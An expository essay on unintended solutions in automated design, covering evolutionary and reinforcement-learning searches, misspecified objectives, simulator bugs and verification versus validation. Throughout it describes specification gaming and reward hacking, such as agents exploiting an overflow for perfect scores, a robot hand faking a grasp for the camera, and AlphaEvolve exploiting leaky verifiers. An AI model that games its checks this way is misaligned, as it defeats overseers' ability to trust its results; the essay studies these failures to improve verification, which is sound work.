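# Unintended solutions in automated engineering design: the record since the 1990s and what it implies for verification

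## How automated design works and what makes a solution unintended

In automated design, a computer proposes many candidate designs, scores each one and bases its next proposals on the best. Engineers have used it since the 1990s to design circuits, antennas, robots, lenses and computer programs. Much of that work uses an evolutionary algorithm, which copies some candidates, changes the copies at random, keeps those with higher scores and repeats the process.

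From early on, these searches returned designs that scored well in ways their makers had not foreseen. Some were useless outside the computer. Some worked only on the chip or at the temperature used in the search, and others were good designs that no engineer had thought of. All three kinds score well, so an engineer who receives such a design has to find out by other means which kind it is.

### The loop, on a small example

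Suppose a wall bracket is a plain aluminium bar that sticks out 100 mm and carries 200 newtons (the weight of about 20 kg) at its free end. The computer may vary two numbers, the bar's width b and its height h, both in millimetres. The numbers in this example are invented, though the mechanics come from textbooks. The engineer wants the bar light and stiff, and so writes an objective function, the formula that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score:

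score = 200 − mass in grams − 100 × deflection in millimetres

An aluminium bar has a mass of 0.27bh grams. The standard formula for a bending beam gives a deflection at the free end of about 11,430/(bh³) millimetres. The computer starts with four random bars, keeps the best two, makes one altered copy of each, and repeats the process with those four.

| Generation | Bar | Width (mm) | Height (mm) | Mass (g) | Deflection (mm) | Score |
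|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, random | 40 | 8 | 86.4 | 0.56 | 57.8 |
| 0 | B, random | 30 | 10 | 81.0 | 0.38 | 80.9 |
| 0 | C, random | 50 | 6 | 81.0 | 1.06 | 13.2 |
| 0 | D, random | 20 | 12 | 64.8 | 0.33 | 102.1 |
| 1 | E, altered copy of D | 16 | 14 | 60.5 | 0.26 | 113.5 |
| 1 | F, altered copy of B | 32 | 9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 73.2 |
| 2 | G, altered copy of E | 10 | 18 | 48.6 | 0.20 | 131.8 |
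| 2 | H, altered copy of D | 22 | 11 | 65.3 | 0.39 | 95.6 |

D and B survive generation 0, E and D survive generation 1, and G and E survive generation 2. The bars are getting taller and narrower because of the formula, although nothing in the program specifies that shape. At constant deflection, bh³ is constant and the mass falls as 1/h², so a taller bar always scores better. If the engineer allows widths down to 2 mm and heights up to 40 mm, the best-scoring bar is a blade 2 mm wide and 40 mm tall. It weighs 21.6 g, deflects 0.09 mm and scores 169.5.

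The design is useless as a bracket. A sideways push of 20 newtons, a tenth of the load, would bend it 3.6 mm, forty times as far as the full load bends it downwards. Its 2 mm edge is also too narrow for a screw.

### Other ways of proposing candidates

Random alteration is only one source of new candidates. Where the score varies smoothly with the design, the computer can calculate which small change would improve it most. Structural engineers do this in topology optimisation, which divides the space a part may occupy into many small elements and decides how much material to put in each. *Sequential topology optimization* (2026) gives the usual statement of the problem:

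minimise J = UᵀKU, subject to KU = F, V(ρ) ≤ V* and 0 ≤ ρₑ ≤ 1

Here ρₑ is the density of material in element e, F the forces on the part, U the displacements they cause and K the matrix of stiffnesses that connects the two. J is the compliance, a measure of how far the part gives under its load, and V* is the most material the engineer will allow. The derivative that steers the search is

∂J/∂ρₑ = −p ρₑᵖ⁻¹ (E₀ − Eₘᵢₙ) uₑᵀkₑ⁰uₑ

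where E₀ and Eₘᵢₙ are the stiffnesses of solid material and of near-void, uₑ holds the element's own displacements, kₑ⁰ is its stiffness matrix for a material of unit stiffness, and p is an exponent that makes half-dense elements a poor bargain. Apart from the minus sign in front, nothing in the product can be negative. More material therefore never makes the part more compliant, and without the limit on volume the optimum is a solid block. *Transformer-based Topology Optimization* (2025) gives exactly this as the reason for the limit. An engineer who forgot it would notice at once, which is more than one can say for most omissions of the kind.

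The way an optimiser proposes designs affects the result. *A differentiable structural analysis framework for high-performance design optimization* (2024) compares five optimisation runs on the same minimum-volume structure. The genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, came close to the result of the paper's own gradient method in a similar time, but its geometry was unlike all the others. Both gradient-free methods reduced the volume faster, but they broke the constraints along the way. One structure is weak evidence for a general rule, though an unfamiliar shape is what one would expect from a search that does not follow the local slope of the score.

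In reinforcement learning, the candidate is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the score is a numerical reward that accumulates as a program tries actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The paper also warns that a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might put things in the wrong cabinets or under the tables.

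Language models can also generate the variations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites the better programs from a population. A fixed piece of code, usually supplied by the user, then runs the new programs and scores the results. In the mode the researchers used most, the evolving programs are search methods. Each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good mathematical object, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of quick trials.

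Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems, of 100 search steps each. All four systems propose programs, evaluate them and feed the results back, but they differ in how they select programs and what they show the language model. The line of descent from the starting program to the final best one was short, with a median depth of six on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most proposals, like bars F and H, did not lead to the final best program. The most common edit was retuning numerical constants, which is roughly what the bracket search does.

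### Simulated and real trials

A computer can score a candidate design by simulating it or by trying it out. Researchers working on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic cells and connections an engineer sets by loading a string of bits, call these approaches extrinsic and intrinsic evolution. In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, Thompson (1995) uses both terms and credits them to Hugo de Garis. In extrinsic evolution, a software simulation of the chip supplies the scores, and the engineer loads only the final design onto real hardware. In intrinsic evolution, the algorithm loads every candidate onto the real chip and measures what it does.

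Simulation suits hardware that can be reconfigured only a few times, and it can run faster than the physical system it models. Its weakness is the reality gap, the difference between a design's performance in simulation and its performance when built. Intrinsic evolution, which tests each candidate design on physical hardware, removes that gap for the chip used in testing but not for other chips, because no two are identical.

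Thompson had another reason to prefer real hardware. Human designers work with simplified models of their components and add constraints that keep the simplifications harmless. For instance, they use a clock to give each component time to settle before its state can affect the rest of the circuit, and they avoid glitches and cross-talk between neighbouring wires. Thompson argued that an evolutionary algorithm does not need the simplified model, so an engineer can drop these constraints and let the search use any physical behaviour of the silicon.

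### Where intent gets lost

Between what an engineer wants and the object that ends up on the wall lie several translations, and each can lose something.

A shelf's owner wants a bracket that holds books for years and survives a knock from a vacuum cleaner. The specification, the written statement of what a design must do and under which conditions, might require a mass below 100 g and a deflection below 1 mm under 200 newtons, which already leaves out the knock. The objective function then replaces the two limits with a weighted sum. Somebody chose the weights, which here make a millimetre of deflection count as much as 100 grams of mass.

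The evaluator comes next. It is everything that produces the score: the objective function, the simulator or test bench, the instruments and the code. For the bracket, it is two lines of algebra, one of which is slightly wrong because the bending formula ignores shear, the sliding of one layer of metal over the next. The formula therefore misses about half a percent of extra deflection for bar A and about 13 percent for the blade. This changes the score by only one point here, but the error grew in the direction the search was moving. The finished object in its surroundings comes last, with its actual alloy and its screws in actual plaster.

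Writers on machine learning use versions of this ladder with fewer levels. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), following Ortega and Maini, separates the ideal specification (what the designer intended) from the design specification (what the designer implemented). *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds what the system actually does. Engineers need the extra levels because a written specification and a measuring apparatus can go wrong independently.

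*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which tests nine deliberately faulty objectives in four simulated environments, divides the faults into three kinds. In misweighting, the formula includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights, as it would if 100 points per millimetre were far too many. In an ontological fault, it measures a stand-in for the intended quality, such as tip deflection in place of "feels solid". In a fault of scope, it measures the right thing over too narrow a range, as with the blade, where only downward deflection counts.

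### Four classes of unintended solution

Sorting cases by the layer at which things went astray gives four classes.

Objective misspecification is a gap between what the objective function rewards and what its author wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), one of two published collections of such cases, describes an evolved lens system that contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The system met the formal specification and beat earlier designs by a factor of two.

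An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well because of an error in the simulator, the test or the scoring code. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, a program for braking aircraft on a carrier deck earned perfect scores by producing forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero.

In physical exploitation, a design relies on a real physical effect that the designers had not considered or had meant to exclude. In the standard example, the circuit described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) told two tones apart with the help of logic cells that had no wired path to its output.

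An unexpected valid solution surprises the engineers but still does what they wanted. One example is the evolved antenna that NASA flew on its ST5 satellites. Another comes from a simulated six-legged robot. The engineers asked for a gait in which no foot touched the ground, and the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses that phrase for any behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the outcome its author intended. This broad term is useful, but it covers both misspecified objectives and many exploits of the evaluator, which need different fixes. The engineer has to add a requirement to rule out a 20-metre lens, but has to fix the code to prevent an overflow, because the requirement was already correct. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* similarly distinguishes capturing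 the task in the reward function from implementing that function on correct assumptions.

A case can belong to two classes at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperatures of the laboratory and depended on quirks of the one chip. That is physical exploitation, and for anyone who wanted a circuit to manufacture it is also objective misspecification, because the circuit was scored on only one chip in one room. The elbow-walker is also harder to classify than it looks. It met the condition set for its feet only because the scoring skipped the first few tenths of a second, which it needed to turn over. Its makers excluded that time deliberately, to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position, so the design still counts as valid. It would have failed if they had cared about the start.

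Another mixed case comes from mathematics, where Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited "leaky" verifiers, for instance when the code approximated a global condition such as positivity with a discrete version. A function can pass such a check and still be negative between the sampled points. The flaw can be attributed to either the formula or the code that evaluates it, and the choice is partly a matter of taste.

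### Verification, validation and surprise

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, down to each "shall" statement. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, preferably under realistic conditions and with typical users. Engineers can do either by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration.

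The blade passes verification. The specification required less than 100 g and less than 1 mm of deflection, and the blade weighs about 22 g and would deflect about 0.1 mm in a test rig that pulled straight down. It fails validation because it cannot withstand someone brushing against the shelf. Ordinary projects can fail in the same way. NASA's *Product Validation* discusses systems that complete verification and then fail a critical phase of validation, and recommends early work on a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the product. It also separates validation, which concentrates on expected conditions, from qualification testing, which includes the worst loads and environments the system must survive. A design's operating envelope is the full range of temperatures, voltages, parts and surroundings in which it has to work.

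In automated design, the evaluator does much of the verification during the search. It scores thousands of candidates, and the winner is the one with the best score. Running the same evaluator on the winner again gives the same score, including any error. To learn something new, the engineer needs a check that the search did not use, such as a different simulator, a physical prototype or a held-out test.

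Surprise is a poor substitute for any of these. Lehman and colleagues define it as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and note that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. It also fades, because the elbow-walker seems obvious to anyone who has heard it explained. Whether a design fails depends on the design and its conditions of use, not on the observer.

An unintended solution can still be correct. While testing a platform for distributed computation, Babak Hodjat obtained a program for a multiplexer (a switch that passes on one chosen input) that seemed to contain too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring and ran the program on every possible input. It was right every time, because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules.

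For the opposite case, suppose the engineer had entered the stiffness of steel, which is three times that of aluminium. The computer would still have returned bars, but each would have bent three times as far as its score implied. Most would have looked ordinary, giving a reviewer no reason to examine them more closely.

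## First-hand reports of objectives that left something out

Most of what engineers know about misspecified objectives comes from the people who wrote those objectives. A researcher runs a search, finds that the winning design is absurd, works out why, changes the objective and tries again. The published paper usually describes only the last attempt. Researchers tell colleagues about the earlier ones, and since 2018 a few researchers have been collecting these stories.

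### Three collections

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, their term for evolutionary processes that run on computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the people who ran the experiments put their names to the accounts. Some of the work dates from the 1990s and was two decades old when they wrote.

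The sequel, by Dharna and colleagues, covers machine learning in general and presents 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented and ten from interviews, blog posts and papers. They advertised for cases on social media and through their own networks, and wrote to researchers who they thought had a suitable story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. They wanted behaviour that turned up while researchers were working on something else, so with one exception they left out staged tests, in which an evaluator sets up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. Only two of the 26 cases involve physical equipment, a circuit board and a fusion reactor. Most of the others come from games, simulated robots and language models.

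The third collection is a public list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, opened in 2018. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced it, Krakovna explains that the list merges several existing ones and invites readers to submit more examples through a form. The post reserves the term "specification gaming" for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and the list excludes solutions that are unexpected but valid. By April 2020, according to *Specification gaming*, the list held about 60 examples.

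These collections overlap, so adding up their entries would count some failures twice. Dharna and colleagues describe two cases that also appear in *Specification gaming*: a boat in a racing game that circles for points instead of finishing, and a robot hand that hovers between a camera and an object so that it appears to be holding the object. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who led the 2020 collection, also co-wrote the 2026 one, as did Krakovna.

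### Designs that lacked a requirement

The 20-metre-thick lens is the plainest example of an omission in the record. An earlier study, using a different kind of optimiser, had identified two families of lens systems as probably optimal. Christian Gagné and colleagues beat those designs by a factor of two with an evolutionary search. The specification evidently had no useful upper limit on thickness, understandably, since no optical designer would draw such a lens. Lehman and colleagues mention no repair, but adding a limit would be a small change. If the advantage came from the extra glass, the limit would remove it, but only a new search with the limit in place could show whether it did.

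Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures had bodies made of connected blocks, with joints driven by small neural networks. His search varied the body and the network together. Sims scored each creature on its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snakelike motion. The search returned tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them a little further.

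A rough calculation shows how easy this solution was. A rigid tower of height H that topples about its foot moves its centre of mass sideways by about H/2. Over ten seconds, that is an average velocity of H/20 per second, so a tower 10 metres tall scores 0.5 metres per second, about the pace of a slow walk, without moving a joint. Doubling the height doubles the score, whereas a walking gait improves only when several joints work together, which a random change seldom achieves.

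Sims wanted creatures to produce their own motion, but neither the original objective nor the fix stated this requirement. Instead, Sims gave each creature time to settle before measurement began, so that anything about to fall had already fallen. This removed the energy stored in the starting posture, which was the only reason falling had scored well. Dharna and colleagues note that reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes in a two-dimensional simulator, which suggests that the weakness lies in the task and that any capable search method would be likely to exploit it.

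Peter Krcah's jumping creatures are more instructive because the attempt to fix the objective also failed. Krcah, who built on Sims's work with different software, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible, and scored each one on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that stood still.

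Krcah therefore changed the objective to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a tower that stood still scored nothing. Some of the new winners were still extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better than before. Krcah looked at their behaviour and found that they were long thin poles with a few large blocks at the top. Each one kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air, where the program measured its height.

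The table compares some creatures under Krcah's two objectives and a possible third, how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting point. The jumper's dimensions come from the experiment, and the other sizes are invented. The figures assume that weight is spread evenly in every creature except the top-heavy pole.

| Creature | Peak height of centre of gravity (cm) | Peak height of the block that started lowest (cm) | Rise of centre of gravity (cm) |
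|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless tower, 60 cm tall | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-heavy pole, 70 cm tall, that falls and flips | about 60 | about 70 | about 0 |
| Body that starts folded 10 cm high and stands up to 80 cm | 40 | 0 | 35 |

The third objective does not fully define a jump, because a creature that merely stands up can also score well on it. Scoring each creature by the smaller of the last two columns would rank the jumper first, as intended, but the table contains only creatures that somebody has already thought of. A search would try many thousands of others, and it is hard to see how Krcah could have known in advance that a given formula was the last one needed.

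*Specification gaming* describes a block-stacking task in which height was also a proxy for the real goal. The researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The trained arm turned the block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. The article notes that the reward did not require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, or its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The researchers probably left out these conditions because they are obvious to anyone who pictures a stack.

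The missing requirement was harder to supply in the seismic case. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues wanted to infer the composition of the ground from the echoes of controlled explosions. They used an evolutionary algorithm to propose underground layouts and scored them with a standard criterion from geology, which measures how well the waves align. The layouts scored very high, but an expert who examined them found chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks and judged that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could accept them as a solution.

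A standard criterion presumably works well enough when geologists propose the layouts, because they propose realistic layers and faults. The search was not restricted in this way. Lehman and colleagues conclude more generally that a scoring formula often leaves out what experts know implicitly, because some solutions seem too ridiculous for experts to think of forbidding. A thickness limit takes only one number, but forbidding implausible geology requires putting a geologist's sense of plausibility into a form that a program can apply, and the account gives no sign that anyone did this.

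Dharna and colleagues add a case in which an incomplete objective could have broken expensive machinery. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion research. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the magnetic coils. The physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers for this job. The first successful version held the plasma stable for two seconds, but it did so by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, a leader of the project, said in a podcast interview that the physicists agreed this was a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again.

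The objective had rewarded a stable plasma but did not penalize strain. The team took the auxiliary coils away from the controller and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without them. This ruled out even gentle use of those coils, which a limit on strain would have allowed, but it was much easier to get right. A limit would have required a reliable model of the strain, and the next search could have exploited any error in that model.

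### Surprises that met the need

A search that is not constrained by engineering habit can also find something useful. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. They first built a library of gaits in simulation with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that divides possible solutions into a grid by their traits and keeps the best one found for each cell. Each cell represented a different combination of the fractions of time that the six feet touched the ground, and the algorithm looked for the fastest gait in each. It found a gait in which the robot walks on its elbows, filling the cell for zero contact by all six feet, which the team had expected to stay empty.

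That gait is a reasonable entry in a library of alternatives for a damaged machine, but it would be a failure on a robot that has to carry a camera the right way up. The robot had time to turn over because the start of its run was unscored. Sims also used an unscored start, to stop creatures from benefiting from a fall.

Sumeet Batra and colleagues later got a similar result with a simulated humanoid. In such tasks, the program normally stops a trial when the torso drops below a set height. This rule saves computing time and makes learning steadier, but it also effectively requires the humanoid to walk upright. Batra and colleagues removed it to see which gaits would appear. They told Dharna and colleagues that they had assumed a gait with no foot contact was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet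 hardly touching the ground. They had asked for variety, so this counts as a valid result. It also shows that a rule programmers add for convenience can enforce part of a specification without anyone noticing until it is removed.

The arm with the disabled gripper is harder to classify. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways of moving a small box to as many positions on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even launch it into a basket. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. In one solution, the arm pushed the box towards its own base, drew the gripper in and swept it fast across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart around the box, and the arm then carried it.

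This method succeeds at moving boxes, but it spoils the experiment, which was about what an arm can do without a grip. Lehman and colleagues therefore list it among the cases that exposed a fault in the set-up. Anyone who had to pay for the grippers might also raise the same objection as the physicists in Lausanne.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici have the strongest evidence for a surprising solution that improved on a textbook design. They built small robots with two wheels, two motors and two light sensors. Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* gives a well-known design for such a machine, which connects each sensor to the motor on the opposite side. Light on the left then speeds up the right wheel, and the robot turns left, towards the light. Watson and Ficici let an evolutionary algorithm set the strengths of the connections to see whether Braitenberg's design would emerge.

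The robots often departed from the textbook design. Some backed into the light while facing the dark. Others moved towards it in eccentric spins, which looks wasteful. Analysis showed that the spinning design worked at higher motor speeds, where the textbook robot could not correct its course quickly enough. It also tolerated hardware differences between robots better and was less likely to get stuck in corners.

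Watson and Ficici also worked out why the search kept finding the spinning solution. Braitenberg's design needs a delicate balance between the connections, so only a tiny part of the range of possible settings produces it, while a very large part produces spinning. This probably also explains why spinning tolerated small differences between motors. A random search is likely to find a design that works over a wide range of settings, and such differences are unlikely to ruin it. The inference would not hold for every search, because a score taken on one robot does not directly reward this tolerance.

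Professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table and that no one could write a meaningful score for one. Bentley responded by scoring separate aspects of a table's function: whether the upper surface was flat, whether the object stayed upright with a mass on top, and whether it was light enough to carry. The formula did not have to mention legs. The search started from random designs and produced the ordinary four-legged table, a table on a small heavy base, and one with a flat base and a weight inside. Somebody built one of the designs, and by 2020 it had been in use for nearly twenty years. Few of the stories have better validation, although nobody planned this use as a test.

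*Specification gaming* places desirable and undesirable novelties on one spectrum and holds that there is no objective way to tell them apart. This is correct if one has only the score, but in several of these cases a change of conditions would separate them. If Sims's trials had lasted 100 seconds instead of ten, a walking creature would have gone ten times as far and a fallen tower no further than before. The spinning robots kept working through changes of this sort, in motor speed and hardware. A borehole would test a seismic layout. For the elbow-walker and the forced gripper, more measurements of the robot would not settle the question. One has to ask the experimenters what they wanted, and they may not have decided until they saw the result.

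### What follows from a collection of stories

A single sound report proves that a failure can happen. In the lens case, a specification that looked complete to specialists was incomplete, and no number of successful searches on other problems would change that. The better reports also establish the cause, because the experimenter changed one thing and checked the result. Sims let the creatures settle first, and falling no longer raised their scores. Krcah stopped rewarding initial height, so a motionless tower scored zero. The tokamak controller still held the plasma after losing its auxiliary coils, so the task had never needed them. These small experiments are better evidence than an odd result accompanied by a guess about its cause. The reports on the lens and the seismic layouts include no such test, so their diagnoses rest on what is plain from looking at the designs.

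Nothing in the collections gives a rate. The number of reports that reach a collector is roughly

R = N × f × d × s

where N is the number of searches people have run, f the fraction that went wrong, d the fraction of those failures that somebody noticed, and s the fraction of the noticed failures that somebody submitted. Suppose there had been a million searches. If one in a hundred went wrong and 0.9 percent of those failures were both noticed and submitted, a collector would receive 90 reports. If one in ten thousand went wrong and 90 percent reached the collector, the total would again be 90. The failure rates differ by a factor of a hundred. These figures are invented, and the 90 submissions that Lehman and colleagues received included successes, but the real total leaves f just as open.

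The reports leave out ordinary runs, because nobody answers a call for surprising stories by describing a search that went as planned. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed, which is more worrying for an engineer. Every failure described above had a conspicuous sign: a lens longer than a bus, a jump ten times too good, coils in use that should have been idle. If one element of a lens system had been slightly too thick to mount, nobody would have noticed until they tried to mount it. The record therefore overrepresents gross errors, which an ordinary inspection would catch.

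The balance between good and bad surprises is no more informative, since the collectors influenced it. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave a sample anecdote to show how surprising a submission should be. Krakovna's list includes only hacks. These sources therefore can't show whether most surprises are harmful.

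Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are selected, but argue that the ordinary literature has a worse bias in the other direction. They say papers omit these episodes partly because many scientists regard surprise as too subjective to report, and partly because the odd result is usually irrelevant to the question under study or gets in its way. Researchers also conventionally present their final successful experiments as if they had run no others, and reviewers often punish those who don't. A newcomer who reads only the papers will thus expect objectives to work the first time. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but the two biases cancel only if they are the same size, and nobody has measured either.

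They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning its outcome. They ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway, and maintain that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. They add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get comical results in new simulations. Some of the accounts, particularly the older ones, may have become more striking in memory, though that would matter more to a study of surprise than to a study of faulty designs.

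"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" says that its list of examples is far from exhaustive and that a gap between what people meant to select and what they did select is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This judgment deserves some weight because it comes from people with decades of practice. But it only ranks kinds of surprise, and would be equally true if surprises came in every second project or in one of a thousand. The paper also concludes that surprise is common, citing the diversity and abundance of its examples. Similar failures in optics, geology and simulated animals do make it unlikely that one careless group or one faulty program is to blame. The number of examples supports much less, because they were sent in answer to a call that went out to a whole field.

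As a next step, Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often their results surprise them. Such a survey would include people whose searches produced no surprises, but it would still depend on what respondents remember and choose to admit. It also could not count flawed designs that satisfied their makers. To count those, someone would have to first define failure, then check every winning design from a known set of searches with a test that played no part in the scoring.

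## Simulator errors: reports, and experiments that checked winners against reality

Sims's toppling towers and Krcah's flipping poles obeyed the laws of motion as their simulators represented them. Other winning designs were evaluator exploits. They scored highly because of mistakes in the physics or the arithmetic, and no real object could match their scores. Sims (1994) warned that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

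### Energy from a time step

Sims also bred creatures for swimming. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator at first used Euler's method, the simplest way to compute motion, which divides time into short steps and treats velocity and force as constant during each one. This worked well for ordinary movement, but in fast movement the errors added up. Some creatures reached impossible speeds in the water by twitching small body parts very quickly.

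A short calculation shows where the energy came from. Suppose a body part swings about its resting position with angular frequency w (2π times the number of swings per second), and the time step is d. At each step, Euler's method replaces the displacement x and the velocity v with

new x = x + dv

new v = v − dw²x

The energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + w²x²), and without friction it should stay constant. If one puts the new values into this formula, the terms containing xv cancel, leaving

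new energy = (1 + w²d²) × old energy

At wd = 0.1 the part's energy grows by 1 percent per step, reaching about 2.7 times its initial value after 100 steps. At wd = 1 the energy doubles every step.

Drag from the water removes energy. If the rate is c per second, the factor per step, averaged over a swing, becomes 1 − cd + w²d², and the part gains energy whenever w²d is greater than c. The table uses invented values of 0.01 seconds for the time step and 2 for c.

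| Swings per second | Energy after 1 second, no drag (correct value 1) | Energy after 1 second, with drag (correct value 0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 33 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 457 | 68 |

A programmer who tested this simulator with a gentle paddling motion would see it lose energy, only a little too slowly. Above about 2.25 swings per second, the simulator adds energy instead, at a rate that grows with the square of the frequency. Every small increase in twitching speed then improves the score, so ordinary random changes can lead a search step by step to faster twitching. Small parts also increase the energy gain, because w² is the stiffness of the joint divided by the inertia of the part.

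One standard fix is to update the position with the new velocity instead of the old one. Without drag, the computed energy then stays bounded as long as wd is below 2. Above 2 it grows again, so a search that can produce even faster twitching also needs a shorter time step or a limit on joint speed.

Creatures bred for jumping exposed a separate bug. When two corners of a creature's own body touched in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. After Sims removed these exploits, the search found many physically valid ways of moving.

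### A time step the robots could change, an overflow and a heap of atoms

Euler's method was equally crude for every creature Sims simulated. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots out of several materials, using a simulator whose accuracy varied from robot to robot. To save computing time, it estimated how fine a time step each robot needed, giving short steps to robots with many cells and long steps to robots with few. The search reduced the robots to a handful of cells. During the resulting long steps, the lowest cells sank through the floor before the program registered a collision and pushed them back up. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

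Suppose a cell is falling at 1 metre per second. It can get at most 1 mm below the floor in a time step of 1 millisecond, and at most 10 mm in a step of 10 milliseconds. If the program pushes the cell back like a spring, with a force proportional to the depth, the energy it gives the cell is proportional to the depth squared. A step ten times as long can therefore give the robot a hundred times as much energy, without the robot doing any work to compress the spring.

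Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the time step was calculated. The last change dealt with the cause. Engineering software often sets its mesh or tolerances from the geometry of the part being tested, so the same weakness could appear wherever a coarser calculation overstates the part's performance.

The overflow in Robert Feldt's 1997 aircraft-braking search was a more abrupt fault. Feldt simulated an aircraft hooking a cable attached to two drums, and evolved programs to set the braking pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the simulator.

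The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, so a force so large that it overflowed to zero received a perfect score. A 16-bit counter returns to zero after 65,535. Standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they overflow, so the simulator presumably converted the force to an integer somewhere. Braking as hard as possible might be enough to trigger the fault, which would explain why the search found it so soon.

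William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new hollow cage related to the buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point.

Lehman and colleagues do not give the physicists' formula, but a textbook one, the Buckingham potential, has a flaw that would produce this result. It sets the energy of two atoms at distance r to

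E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants. At the distances found in real materials, the first term keeps atoms from crowding together. As r shrinks to zero, however, the first term rises only to A, while the second falls without limit. Two atoms in the same place therefore have an energy of minus infinity, which no cage can beat. Nobody notices this when simulating a crystal, because the atoms never get that close.

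The physicists changed their model to prevent atoms from overlapping, and Punch's team ran the search again. The new structures also had very low energy and broke a different law of physics. The physicists then left the collaboration. Like the geologists' scoring criterion, their model presumably worked well on the kinds of candidates experts study.

A simulator error can also make a task harder. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen used a newly modified simulator to evolve controllers that moved a robot arm to a target in mid-air. The controllers completed the task, but the search took five times as long as before, which was the only sign of a bug. When the researchers watched the arm, they found that the modification had disabled its main motor. The arm was turning its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

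Simulations built on established software can also be exploited. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The set-up let players push themselves along without touching the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. Hiders got rid of ramps by pressing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a new version of Sims's experiment on ordinary PCs, also discusses deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines.

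The causes of most of these failures are well established because a programmer can trace an arithmetic fault line by line. But as with faulty objectives, the reports cover only errors large enough to notice. Measuring smaller errors requires running the winning designs on a real machine.

### How much noise to add

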